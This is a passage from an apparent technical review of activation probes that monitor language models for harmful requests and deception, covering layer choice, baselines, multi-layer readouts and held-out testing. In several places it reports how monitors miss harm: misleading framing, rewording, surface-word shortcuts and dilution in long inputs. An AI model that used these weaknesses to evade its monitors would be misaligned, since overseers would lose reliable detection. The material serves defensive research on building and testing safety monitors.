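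In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) had too few harmless instructions to set reliable thresholds at a 1% false positive rate. They had only 40 to 47, so each threshold was set above the highest-scoring one. In one case, the threshold was 0.0009, and the probe flagged 6 of 10 harmless instructions for a new task. They describe their flag rates for probes as indicative only.

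### When the search picks the input

Karne and Balaji's study also contains a warning about the sweep itself. They tested models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. The instructions covered five kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, and each gave a reason. For each of 51 harmful reasons, the data includes a harmless control and three versions that imply the harm, state it as a fact or announce it outright. They trained linear probes to distinguish the most explicit versions from the controls, using the hidden state averaged over the instruction. They held out one task at a time and chose the layer on the other four.

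When every layer was available, the search selected the input end of both robot models. In OpenVLA-OFT, it selected layer 0, the token embeddings, in four of five rounds. The AUROC at the input end was 0.96 to 1.00, no better than that of a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts. The words alone were enough to separate the classes, and the search found the layer where word counts are easiest to read.

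This happened even though all four versions had similar lengths and named the task in the same words. In the three sets of examples the paper prints, every harmless control contains the word "please" and no harmful version does. If the other 48 sets follow the same pattern, a probe could succeed by detecting politeness.

Karne and Balaji responded by excluding the first quarter of the layers, a limit they fixed before seeing any results from the restricted search. In OpenVLA-OFT, the search then chose layers 22, 15, 11, 24 and 21 over its five rounds. For harm stated as a fact, the AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.99 for the bag of words. Excluding early layers keeps the search away from the embeddings, but it solves less of the problem than better data and a baseline do, because a probe at layer 15 can still use the same words. It could also rule out a layer that works, such as the second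 of 32 layers in Dong and colleagues' work, which reached an AUROC of 0.934 on new attacks, tasks and agent instructions.

### Baselines and control tasks

The developer first trains a bag-of-words baseline, a logistic regression on word counts, with the same splits and labels as the probes, and reports its score beside the layer curve. If the best layer scores no higher than the baseline, the probe may still be using meaning, but the developer can't tell from this data. Simpler baselines are useful too. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* compares its probes with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions at the same layer.

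Acharya and colleagues subtract the best of several such baselines from every probe's accuracy, which changed one of their conclusions. When they compared the probe with always guessing the most common letter, some information about a word's last letter seemed to remain at the end of a prompt that didn't ask about it. Almost none remained when they compared the probe with predictors that used the word's length and its set of letters.

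A second check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole sweep, including the choice of layer. The best validation score then shows how much the search can gain from luck. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless validation examples, the best of 36 independent layers would have an AUROC of about 0.54 on shuffled labels. To check whether related examples appear in both the training and validation data, the developer can give all examples from the same scenario the same random label. If the AUROC is then well above the level expected from luck, the probe has probably memorised scenarios that appear in both sets.

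Shuffling the labels would not have exposed the problem in the robot study. It breaks the link between "please" and the label, so a probe on the embeddings would have dropped to chance accuracy and the original result would have looked sound. Karne and Balaji instead suggest controls with matched vocabulary.

Matched pairs control for surface cues most tightly, because the two texts differ only in what makes one harmful. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes on harmful prompts and on cleaned versions that kept the structure but had harmless content. When the ordinary training prompts came from the Dolly collection, the probes correctly classified at least 99% of the original prompts but only 18% to 37% of the cleaned ones. The paper attributes this to the probes' reliance on instruction-like phrasing and words common in harmful requests. Including such pairs in the validation set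 would favor layers where probes rely less on these cues.

The two versions in a matched pair need the same context as well as the same probed text. To train their deception probes, Bajwa and Poesio used the same unfinished statement in both versions and changed only the system prompt, which told the model to be honest or deceptive. They excluded the system prompt from the probe's input, so the two versions are identical at layer 0 and a probe there can't beat chance. This rules out the failure in the robot study. But attention can copy the word "deceptive" into later tokens, so a probe at layer 12 might detect the instruction rather than any intention to deceive.

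*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a probe with a problem in its training data that moving to a later layer did not fix. The probe was trained on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. Validation data of the same kind would have selected layer 4, so the researchers chose layer 22 using a separate set of role-play examples. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.862 when they came with a different system prompt from the true ones. When both kinds of answer followed the same prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, which is below chance.

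## Reading several layers, or one component inside a layer

A layer sweep trains a probe at every layer and keeps only one. A developer can instead combine several layers in one readout. Two published readouts that do this scored five to eight F1 points higher than a linear probe on a single layer, though part of that lead probably comes from a more flexible classifier rather than the extra layers. A developer can also stay at one layer and read a different component of it, such as its attention output.

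### Ways to combine layers

The simplest method joins the hidden states end to end, which is called concatenation, and trains a linear probe on the result. Multiplying a joined vector by a joined list of weights is the same as scoring each layer and adding up the scores:

p = σ(w(1)·h(1) + w(2)·h(2) + … + w(L)·h(L) + b)

A joint probe's weights for all layers are trained together, so it can use one layer to correct another. Suppose a number in layer 20 is +1 or −1 depending on a text's topic, and a number in layer 30 is the sum of that topic value and a harm value, which is +1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones. If topic and harm are unrelated, the layer 30 number is 2, 0 or −2, and it is 0 for half the texts. A probe on layer 30 can only guess when the number is 0, so it is right on 75% of texts overall. A probe on layer 20 is right on 50%. A joint probe is right on every text because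 it can subtract the layer 20 number from the layer 30 number to get the harm value.

Subtraction is useful in a real transformer because each hidden state is a running sum. Subtracting the state after layer 20 from the state after layer 30 leaves everything that layers 21 to 30 added. A linear probe on all the layers can therefore weight each layer's contribution separately, while a probe on layer 30 alone has to use one set of weights for the total. The probe on all the layers can also read a feature that one layer writes and a later layer erases.

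A second method trains a separate probe at each layer and averages the scores:

s = [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(L)] / L, with s(l) = w(l)·h(l) + b(l)

This would not help in the topic example, because the separate probe on layer 20 has nothing to learn. Averaging mainly reduces noise, and it works best when the layers make different mistakes. If the noise in any two layers' scores has correlation ρ, averaging n layers multiplies the noise by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.68, the value from the earlier example of two disagreeing probes, averaging five layers cuts the noise by 14%, and no number of layers can cut it by more than 18%. The noise should be less correlated between distant layers than between neighbours, so averaging layers 12, 20 and 28 will probably work better than averaging 21, 22 and 23, if all three detect harm about equally well.

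Layers are rarely equally good, so a third method gives each a weight, α(l), and adds up the weighted scores. The developer can fit the weights on validation data or calculate them from each probe's accuracy. Another option is to train one probe on a weighted average of the hidden states, but then the probe's single set of coefficients has to suit every layer. In Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros's models, the directions that separated self-harm posts were very different in early and late layers, so averaging those layers' states would weaken the signal. One of Meyoyan and Del Corro's probes learns a weight for every token as well as every layer.

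A fourth method keeps only some of the numbers from each layer, usually those with the largest weights in that layer's probe, and joins them.

| Method | Score before the sigmoid | Fitted values for Qwen3-4B's 36 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Joined states | Σ w(l)·h(l) + b | 92,161, fitted together |
| Averaged scores | (1/L) Σ s(l) | 92,196, in 36 separate fits |
| Weighted scores | Σ α(l) s(l) | 92,232 |
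| Weighted states | w·[Σ α(l) h(l)] + b | 2,597 |
| Selected numbers, joined | As for joined states, with fewer inputs | Depends on how many are kept |

### What the extra layers cost

Reading all layers adds negligible arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on all layers of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per state takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 21,000 times as many.

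The larger number of weights matters more during training. With 92,160 inputs and 4,000 labelled texts, a linear probe can almost always fit every training label, even if the labels are random. The developer then relies on regularisation to find weights that also work on new texts, and should retune its strength for the joined probe instead of reusing the single-layer value.

Reading more layers also means moving more data. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the hidden states of Qwen3-4B take up 10 megabytes at one layer and 369 megabytes at all 36. A linear probe in deployment doesn't need to keep these states, because the server can calculate each layer's score as soon as the layer finishes, add it to a running total and discard the state.

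Developers need the states many times during training. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving them from GPU memory to ordinary memory or storage took far longer than recomputing them, so they ran the language model inside the training loop and trained several versions of the probe on each fresh batch of states. Odonnat and colleagues average the states across tokens first and write only the averages to disk. This is simpler for a developer who has already chosen mean pooling, because each text takes 184 kilobytes regardless of its length.

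The readout can't finish until the model has computed the deepest layer it uses, so a probe on all the layers can't trigger a change to a middle layer in the same pass. A readout can stop partway through the model, as one version of TACIT does by using only layers 1 to 22. The classifier can also add a delay, as Meyoyan and Del Corro's attention probe did.

### SIREN

SIREN, which Jiao and colleagues published in April 2026, combines selection, layer weights and a neural network. It first averages the hidden states over all tokens at each layer and trains a linear probe that minimises

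average prediction loss + λ × Σ |w(j)|

The second term is an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero or close to it, unlike a penalty on squared weights. SIREN then sorts a layer's weights by size and keeps the largest ones until their combined share of the total exceeds a threshold, η. If five weights make up 50%, 30%, 10%, 6% and 4% of the total and η is 0.85, SIREN keeps the first three. Jiao and colleagues call the selected numbers "safety neurons". A weight's size is a fair measure of importance only if the numbers have similar spreads, because a number that varies less needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

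Each layer also gets a weight based on its probe's validation F1, f(l):

α(l) = (f(l) − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

If the worst layer scores 70 and the best 79, a layer that scores 76 gets a weight of 0.67. The best layer always gets 1 and the worst 0, however small the gap between them, so a layer that scores 78.5 would get 0 if every other layer scored between 78.6 and 79.

SIREN multiplies the selected numbers by their layer's weight, joins them, and passes them to a neural network with two or three hidden layers. Jiao and colleagues trained it on 236,528 prompts and answers from seven safety datasets. On Qwen3-4B, this took six hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. The language model stayed frozen. They compared the result with guard models that other developers had made by fine-tuning the same four base models:

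| Base model | SIREN, mean macro-F1 | Guard model, mean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

The researchers trained SIREN on other examples from the same seven datasets but used the guard models as released, so part of SIREN's lead comes from training on each dataset's labels. It still scored lower than Qwen3Guard-4B on two of the seven, ToxicChat (83.5 to 84.9) and WildGuard (88.3 to 90.6).

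Jiao and colleagues also trained SIREN on the internal states of the guard models. SIREN scored 87.6 on Qwen3Guard-4B and 87.1 on LlamaGuard3-8B, less than a point above its scores on the ordinary models they came from. LlamaGuard3-8B's own verdicts scored only 77.0. Its internal states therefore held enough information for a classifier to match these labels, and much of the shortfall in its verdicts probably comes from a definition of harm that differs from the labels'.

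Discarding numbers had little effect on SIREN's accuracy and made the readout smaller. When SIREN kept all the numbers, it scored 84.9 on Qwen3-0.6B and 85.7 on Llama-3.2-1B, within a point of its best results. On Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 84.0 with 571 of about 32,700 numbers and 85.8 with 4,214.

**Layer weights.** The weights raised the average by 1.3 points over treating all layers equally, on both models tested (Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B). Nearly half of that increase came from OpenAI Moderation, the smallest dataset at 1,344 examples, where the gains were 3.8 and 4.5 points. Most of the other gains were about a point or less.

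The benefit of SIREN's layer weights is a little surprising, because the neural network can undo any weight except zero. If SIREN halves every number from a layer, the network can double its own weights on those numbers and produce the same output. The gain must come from dropping the worst layer or from the way training proceeds, since inputs that start out small have less influence at first. A developer who standardises the inputs after applying the layer weights would cancel every weight except the zero.

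The weights also depend on the quality of the validation data. On data like Karne and Balaji's robot instructions, where the words alone separated the classes, SIREN's formula would give the earliest layers some of the highest weights. A classifier that reads every layer can still learn shortcuts, because its inputs include the early layers, where word counts are easiest to read.

In the streaming test described earlier, Jiao and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and only reasoning traces that contained an unsafe passage. SIREN's lead over the streaming version of Qwen3Guard therefore reflects higher recall, but the test didn't measure false alarms. A detector that was more likely to flag any text, safe or unsafe, would also have come out ahead. An operator would need to run both detectors on harmless traces and set them to the same false positive rate before choosing between them.

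In this test, SIREN caught more unsafe passages with Qwen3-0.6B than with Qwen3-4B, although the larger model did better on complete texts. Jiao and colleagues suggest that features learned from whole texts may transfer better to partial ones in small models, but they don't claim to have explained the result. Anyone building a streaming detector should compare base models on partial texts as well as complete ones.

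### More layers or a more flexible classifier

On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probe scored about 79 and SIREN scored 86.7. Jiao and colleagues attribute the gain of nearly eight points to combining layers. But the classifier changed at the same time, from a linear probe with 2,560 weights to a neural network with about 14 million trained parameters. To separate the two effects, we need four results, and the paper reports two:

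| | Best single layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | About 79 | Not reported |
| Neural network | Not reported | 86.7 |

The extra layers would add less than two points if a neural network on the best single layer scored 85, but nearly seven if it scored 80. A non-linear classifier could plausibly account for much of the gain, because it can combine features that a layer holds separately, such as whether a text recommends an action and whether the action is dangerous. With more than 200,000 training examples, it also has enough data to learn such combinations without overfitting badly. Refined readouts raised TACIT's score by a similar amount, from 80.7 to 86.2.

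A developer who has already stored one pooled vector per layer can get the missing results in an afternoon by training both kinds of classifier on the best layer and on all layers. If the neural network does as well on one layer as on all of them, reading one layer is the better choice because it needs less data movement and can finish earlier.

Adding inputs can also make a readout worse. Jiao and colleagues used a small neural network, trained on held-out data, to combine the outputs of SIREN classifiers on different language models. Combining three models gave a score of 87.7, one point above the best single model, but combining Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B gave 85.2, lower than either model alone. The second model adds information, so the loss must come from how the combination was trained. The same could happen when combining layers.

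Cunningham and colleagues give clearer evidence that extra layers help, because their probe stays linear. They trained it to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using the joined states of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, a large Anthropic model. The training labels applied to whole exchanges, so to get a score at every token, the researchers averaged each probe's output over 16 tokens and, during training, gave the most weight to the positions where the probe was most confident of harm.

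They tested the probes on about 7,000 attempts by human testers to extract dangerous information, and set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. An attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and the probe never flagged it while the model was writing. When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The paper reports that every probe reading fewer layers missed more attacks, but it shows the results by layer count only in a chart.

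A success rate of 1.4% would be about 100 successful attacks if all 7,000 attempts count, so the standard error is at least 0.14 percentage points. It is probably larger, because one tester's attempts tend to resemble each other. If performance drops by a few tenths of a point when some layers are removed, the difference could be noise, although a steady decline as more layers are removed would be harder to dismiss. The researchers also don't explain in their discussion of the result how they chose the layers for the smaller probes. A single layer chosen by a careful sweep might do better than one chosen for even spacing.

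The all-layer probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, when its threshold was set to let through about as few attacks. WildChat contains mostly everyday conversation, so if the threshold is set on it, false alarms in the field that the monitor is meant to protect can go unnoticed. Operators comparing one layer with many should include harmless questions from that field.

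Cunningham and colleagues then averaged the scores of the probe and the fine-tuned classifier. The combination missed fewer attacks than either alone. It also missed fewer than a combination of two fine-tuned classifiers, whose scores agreed more closely. The researchers chose the best weighting on the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well, so that choice can't explain much of the gain. Averaging works best when the detectors make different mistakes, and the mistakes of a probe and a separate model seem to differ more than those of two separate models.

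In one arrangement, the probe checked everything and the server ran the fine-tuned classifier only when the probe's score was high. This arrangement stopped more attacks than the fine-tuned classifier alone and used about one-hundredth of the compute. If an operator has some compute to spare, running a second classifier on suspicious cases may help more than having the probe read additional layers.

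### Components inside a layer

So far, reading a layer has meant reading its output, the value of the residual stream after both of its parts have added their results. Odonnat and colleagues tested eight places inside each layer. In order, they are:

1. the first normalisation, which rescales the incoming state
2. the attention part's result
3. the residual stream after that result has been added
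4. the second normalisation, which rescales the state again
5. the first linear step of the feedforward part
6. the activation, the feedforward part's non-linear step
7. the feedforward part's result
8. the residual stream after that result has been added, which is the layer's usual output

The researchers trained linear probes at every layer and every place within it, in nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They averaged the activations over all tokens except special tokens. The 24 classification tasks, in 31 languages, were general ones such as sorting news by topic and judging sentiment, so the results still need to be tested on safety monitors.

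In eight of the nine models, the best combination of layer and place used the second normalisation. The usual output was never the best. The table gives each model's accuracy from the final layer's usual output, followed by the change in percentage points at 60% depth:

| Model | Final layer, usual output | 60% depth, usual output | 60% depth, second normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.5% | +0.6 | +2.1 |
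| Qwen3-4B | 56.6% | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.6% | +0.7 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9% | +0.8 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | +1.0 | +2.6 |

Reading the usual output at 60% depth instead of the final layer gained half a point on average, while reading the second normalisation at that depth gained 2.4 points. Choosing the best layer for each model but keeping the usual output achieved only 39% of the largest gain available, compared with 86% for the second normalisation at a fixed 60% depth. On these tasks, the choice of component mattered more than the exact choice of layer.

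The researchers picked the second normalisation and the 60% depth after seeing the test results, which makes the 2.4-point gain slightly too high. The bias should be small, because they used the same settings for all nine models and every model improved. The gain is less reliable for a single task. Accuracy rose in 78% of the 216 model-task combinations and stayed the same or fell in the rest.

In its common form, the normalisation divides a token's state by its typical size and multiplies each number by a learned constant, g(j):

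output(j) = g(j) × a(j) / √(average of a(k)² over all k)

Here, a is the residual stream after the attention part. Normalising it adds no information and removes the state's length, so the gain must come from the format. One likely reason is that normalising makes every token count about equally in the average. For example, if two tokens have the states (30, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (15, 0.5), which mostly describes the first token. Dividing each state by its typical size before averaging gives about (0.7, 0.7).

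If this explanation is right, the gain should shrink for a probe that reads only the last token, because there is nothing to average. Standardising the pooled vectors wouldn't produce the same gain, because the tokens with long vectors have already dominated the average by then. A developer can test the explanation by dividing each token's usual output by its typical size before pooling. If that closes the gap, the developer can keep the probe on the usual output and add this step in one line of code.

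Reading the second normalisation takes no more computation than reading the layer's output, as both have the same number of values. It is also available slightly earlier, before the feedforward part has run. Hugging Face's usual list of hidden states doesn't include it, so the developer has to attach a hook, a small function that copies a component's input or output during the pass. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers' 60% corresponds to layer 22, which is also where Jiao and Anderson's sweep for unsafe agent records peaked.

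The best component is different in image models. Odonnat and colleagues ran the same comparison on 15 image models and 18 image datasets, and the activation inside the feedforward part was best in 65% of cases, most often at the final layer. This activation has more values than the layer's output, four times as many in some of these models, so a probe on it needs more weights. A rule learned from one kind of model may not hold for another, and the best component could also differ between safety data and general text.

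They also probed an image model at every layer before and after fine-tuning it on the new task. Before fine-tuning, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer when the new pictures were very different from those the model had trained on. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose through the last layer. This agrees with Jiao and Anderson's finding that fine-tuning a language model on agent records moved its best layer towards the end.

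### Attention outputs in a safety monitor

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) tested the choice of component on safety data. The system trains a detector for 23 simple elements of a conversation, such as making a threat or discussing taxes, and an operator combines these elements into rules. For example, the rule for a tax scam requires both a threat and the topic of taxation. A rule can fire even if its elements appear at different points in the conversation.

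The detector is a small recurrent network that processes the tokens in order. For each token, it receives the joined attention outputs of a block of middle layers. The researchers tried four blocks in Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, and got the best results from layers 13 to 26. That block gives 57,344 numbers per token, but the system added only 0.21 ms to the 31.8 ms the model took for each token, so a wide input need not be slow if the classifier is small.

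Rozenfeld and colleagues compared attention outputs with values inside the feedforward part, which they call hidden states even though they are not the residual stream. For each of nine kinds of misuse, they used 100 misuse conversations and 500 harmless conversations on related topics, all written by GPT-4.1. A separate set contained ordinary harmless conversations.

| Conversations | Recall, feedforward values | Recall, attention outputs | False positives, feedforward values | False positives, attention outputs |
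|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist content | 31% | 100% | 6% | 9% |
| Online-shopping scam | 79% | 89% | 47% | 14% |
| Tax scam | 76% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| SQL injection, an attack on databases | 98% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all nine kinds | 82.3% | 95.5% | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Ordinary conversations | – | – | 20.4% | 1.0% |

More than half of the difference in average recall comes from racist content. Without it, the averages are 88.8% and 95.0%. The rule for racist content requires the model to be creating content, to mention ethnicity or race, and to express hate or a threat. The rule against anti-LGBTQ content is the same except for the topic, and the feedforward values reached a recall of 95% there, so the detector for the topic of race is the most likely cause of the low recall. A badly set threshold for that detector could produce the 31%, in which case the figure is weak evidence about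 feedforward values in general.

The false positives are better evidence for attention outputs. Changing the threshold usually moves recall and false positives in the same direction, but attention outputs had higher average recall and fewer false positives. The drop from 20.4% to 1.0% on ordinary conversations is also too large to attribute to a single kind of misuse. Part of the drop could still come from the number of inputs. There are about four times as many feedforward values as attention outputs, and the researchers trained on only 300 examples of each element, so the feedforward detector could overfit more easily.

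Rozenfeld and colleagues did not compare attention outputs with the second normalisation or with the layer's usual output, which most probes read. Odonnat and colleagues did test attention outputs, but these were not part of the best combination in at least eight of the nine language models. Their tests averaged over whole texts and read one layer at a time, while GAVEL reads many layers token by token. We don't know which of these differences matters.

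A developer who wants to try components should limit the search. A model with 36 layers and eight places to read in each offers 288 probes. If all of them were equally good and their errors were independent, the best validation score would be about 2.9 standard errors too high, compared with 2.1 for an ordinary sweep. With 1,000 examples and 80% accuracy, 2.9 standard errors is 3.6 points, more than the second normalisation gained in any model but one on general text. It's safer to run the usual sweep first, then try the second normalisation and the attention output at the chosen layer, which adds only two candidates.

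## Testing the chosen layer on new data and new model versions

In a layer sweep, developers choose the layer that scores best on validation data, which usually comes from the same collections as the training data. In deployment, the monitor processes text from other sources. When Jiao and Anderson withheld each benchmark from training, their linear probe's macro-F1 fell from 80.7 to 62.6. The best layers in a sweep often differ by only a point or two, so a drop that large could easily change their order. Developers can check for this before deployment by testing the probes on entire sources left out of training. They also need to retest after changing the model, because a probe's weights are fitted to one version's hidden states.

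### Holding out one source at a time

In leave-one-source-out testing, the developer trains a classifier on every data source except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this method to 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of harmful requests, attacks on chatbots and ordinary text. A logistic regression on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset supplies both training and test examples, but 0.912 in leave-one-source-out testing. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

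Part of the reason is that six of the datasets contain only harmful prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can get the label right by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier on the raw hidden states identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time. Even on a dataset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy was 25 points lower when the probe had not trained on it.

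To choose a layer this way, the developer repeats the whole sweep for each held-out source. The hidden states are already on disk, so only the scaling, the probes and the regularisation need fitting again. The table shows invented results for four layers and four sources, as recall at a fixed false positive rate:

| Layer | Familiar data | A held out | B held out | C held out | D held out | Mean of A–D | Worst of A–D |
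|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 93% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 76% | 78% | 74% |
| 20 | 95% | 86% | 79% | 85% | 82% | 83% | 79% |
| 28 | 96% | 84% | 80% | 88% | 72% | 81% | 72% |
| 36 | 97% | 88% | 70% | 83% | 67% | 77% | 67% |

Layer 36 scores highest on familiar data but has the lowest average on new sources. Layer 20 is best on only one held-out source, but it comes second on the other three and never falls below 79%. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Between the layers' ranking on familiar data and their rankings on the four held-out sources, it is 0.8, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.8. The average is 0.05, so the ordinary sweep would not help predict how these layers rank on new sources.

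The chosen layer's 83% is slightly too high because the same scores were used to choose it. Choosing the layer on three held-out sources and scoring it on the fourth, with each source taking a turn as the fourth, gives a fairer estimate. This selects layer 20 when A, B or C is the fourth source, but layer 28 when D is, and layer 28's recall on D is only 72%. The average is 80.5%, which is a better forecast for a fifth source. A stricter version would also keep the fourth source out of the training data while choosing the layer.

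Closely related datasets should count as one source. Fomin merged two datasets that used the same system prompts, since holding out one while training on the other would have been a weak test. AUROC can't be computed on a source with only one class, so the developer can instead set the threshold on harmless texts from the other sources, then measure recall on a harmful-only source or the false positive rate on a harmless-only one. The same table should include a bag-of-words baseline, because a layer near the input can score highest on vocabulary alone.

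### How layers compare on unfamiliar data

Few studies score the same layers on both familiar and new data. *False Sense of Security* does so for three depths. Its probes learned to separate harmful questions from the BeaverTails evaluation set from ordinary instructions, using the last token. The test on new data used AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts. Each cell gives accuracy on familiar data, then on AdvBench:

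| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.2%, 24.0% | 99.7%, 38.4% | 99.6%, 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9%, 23.3% | 99.6%, 31.7% | 99.5%, 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1%, 32.5% | 99.9%, 46.0% | 99.6%, 43.4% |

The middle layer is best on familiar data in all three models, but its lead over the last layer is at most 0.3 points, which is less than one text out of the roughly 200 tested. On AdvBench, the middle layer stays ahead in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama, where it led by only 0.1 points on familiar data, the last layer is 10 points better on AdvBench.

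More seriously, every probe missed more than half of the new harmful prompts. AdvBench has no harmless prompts, so these figures measure only recall at one threshold, and a lower threshold would catch more. But Llama's last-layer probe already flagged 14% of the harmless prompts in another unfamiliar dataset, so lowering its threshold would raise a false-positive rate that is already high.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) found a different pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it tested probes on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a dataset new to the probes. Accuracy was high at intermediate layers but lower at the earliest and latest layers, where the probes labelled more of the prompts safe. With a fixed threshold, accuracy can fall this way because all the scores have shifted down, even if harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones.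 The harmless test set can't show whether this happened, because it consisted of school mathematics problems, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests.

In Fomin's held-out tests on Llama-3.1-8B, layer 27 (88% depth, counting layers from 0 to 31) classified 82.3% of prompts correctly, compared with 81.8% for the final layer. The choice of token affected accuracy far more. On HarmBench, reading the last formatting token before the answer instead of the user's last token raised accuracy at the final layer from 43% to 65%. On the llmail dataset, the user's last token was more accurate, at 71% compared with 29%.

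*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) concludes that intermediate layers are more robust than final ones to distribution shift. The shift it studies is between the images a vision model was trained on and the images used for probing, and each probe is trained and tested on the same kind of image. This is a reason to try intermediate layers when a monitor covers an unusual subject, but it doesn't show that a probe at such a layer will work on text unlike the probe's own training data.

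No depth is reliably more robust in these results, which agrees with the differences between models that Dong and colleagues found on unseen attacks.

### Surface patterns and missed evidence

*False Sense of Security* attributes these failures to the same reliance on phrasing and vocabulary that it found with its cleaned prompts. Simple classifiers that count words or short word sequences reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the familiar data, so the probes could score well there without learning anything deeper. Rewording the cleaned prompts to remove their instruction-like phrasing raised accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B from about 21% to at least 96%, although the content was harmless both times. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process.

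Apart from the comparison of three depths, these experiments mainly read the last token at the final layer, so we don't know whether probes at middle layers rely on phrasing as much. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the three models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets, so the probes' failure isn't a limit of the underlying models. A probe that reads the hidden state after such a question might hold up better on new data, though the paper didn't test this.

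Reading only the last token creates a separate risk. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested probes built like those in SafeSwitch on harmful requests, both plainly worded and inside misleading framing. The framing reduced detection from 95% to 72% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 95% to 64% on OLMo3-7B. The same probes flagged 23% and 36%, respectively, of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so lowering the threshold would not have been a good remedy.

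Doda then applied each probe to every token of the prompts it had missed. The original request could still be located in 87 of Llama's 250 misses, and in all 87 the probe gave the request a high score but the last token a low one. This may not mean that the evidence faded before the last token, because the probe was trained only on final tokens and also gave a high score to some token in every harmless test prompt. Taking the maximum score over tokens therefore flagged every prompt, harmful or not.

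Modelling the whole sequence of hidden states worked better. Doda reduced each state to 64 numbers, fitted one sequence model to plain harmful prompts and another to harmless prompts, and compared how well each model matched a new prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, this caught 98% of the disguised requests and flagged 9.5% of the harmless prompts. Doda presents it as a diagnostic method, not a finished detector. The study doesn't compare layers, so the last token might retain more of the evidence at another layer. A developer whose last-token sweep gives the best results at a late layer should repeat the sweep with a readout that uses earlier tokens.

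### Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. All the probes read the same layer, halfway through the model. The standard training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. The tests included harmful requests surrounded by code from public repositories, in inputs of up to about a million tokens.

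| Classifier | Missed attacks in long inputs | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Missed attacks spread over several turns | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.4% |
| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
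| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages over all tokens, which dilutes a short harmful request. An attention probe learns to give relevant tokens more weight, but in long inputs this isn't enough. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt with 900 other tokens, the harmful ones make up 94% of the weighted average. With 900,000 other tokens, their share is 1.6%. In the paper's results on long inputs, attention probes missed 88% of attacks and raised no false alarms, although the paper introduces its new designs by saying that attention probes raise too many alarms on such inputs.

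The MultiMax probe takes the highest token score instead of an average, so added text can't dilute it. The selected design first averages within short windows. For one set of attention weights a(j) and token scores v(j), it computes

score = max over t of [Σ a(j) v(j) / Σ a(j)], with j running from t − 9 to t

Each average covers ten tokens, however long the input is. But taking a maximum gives a long input more chances to trigger a false alarm. One version of MultiMax with more sets of weights flagged 82% of long harmless inputs when its threshold was chosen on short ones.

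Adding long inputs to the attention probe's training data also fixed the problem, reducing missed attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to look natural, compared with 48% for the linear probe.

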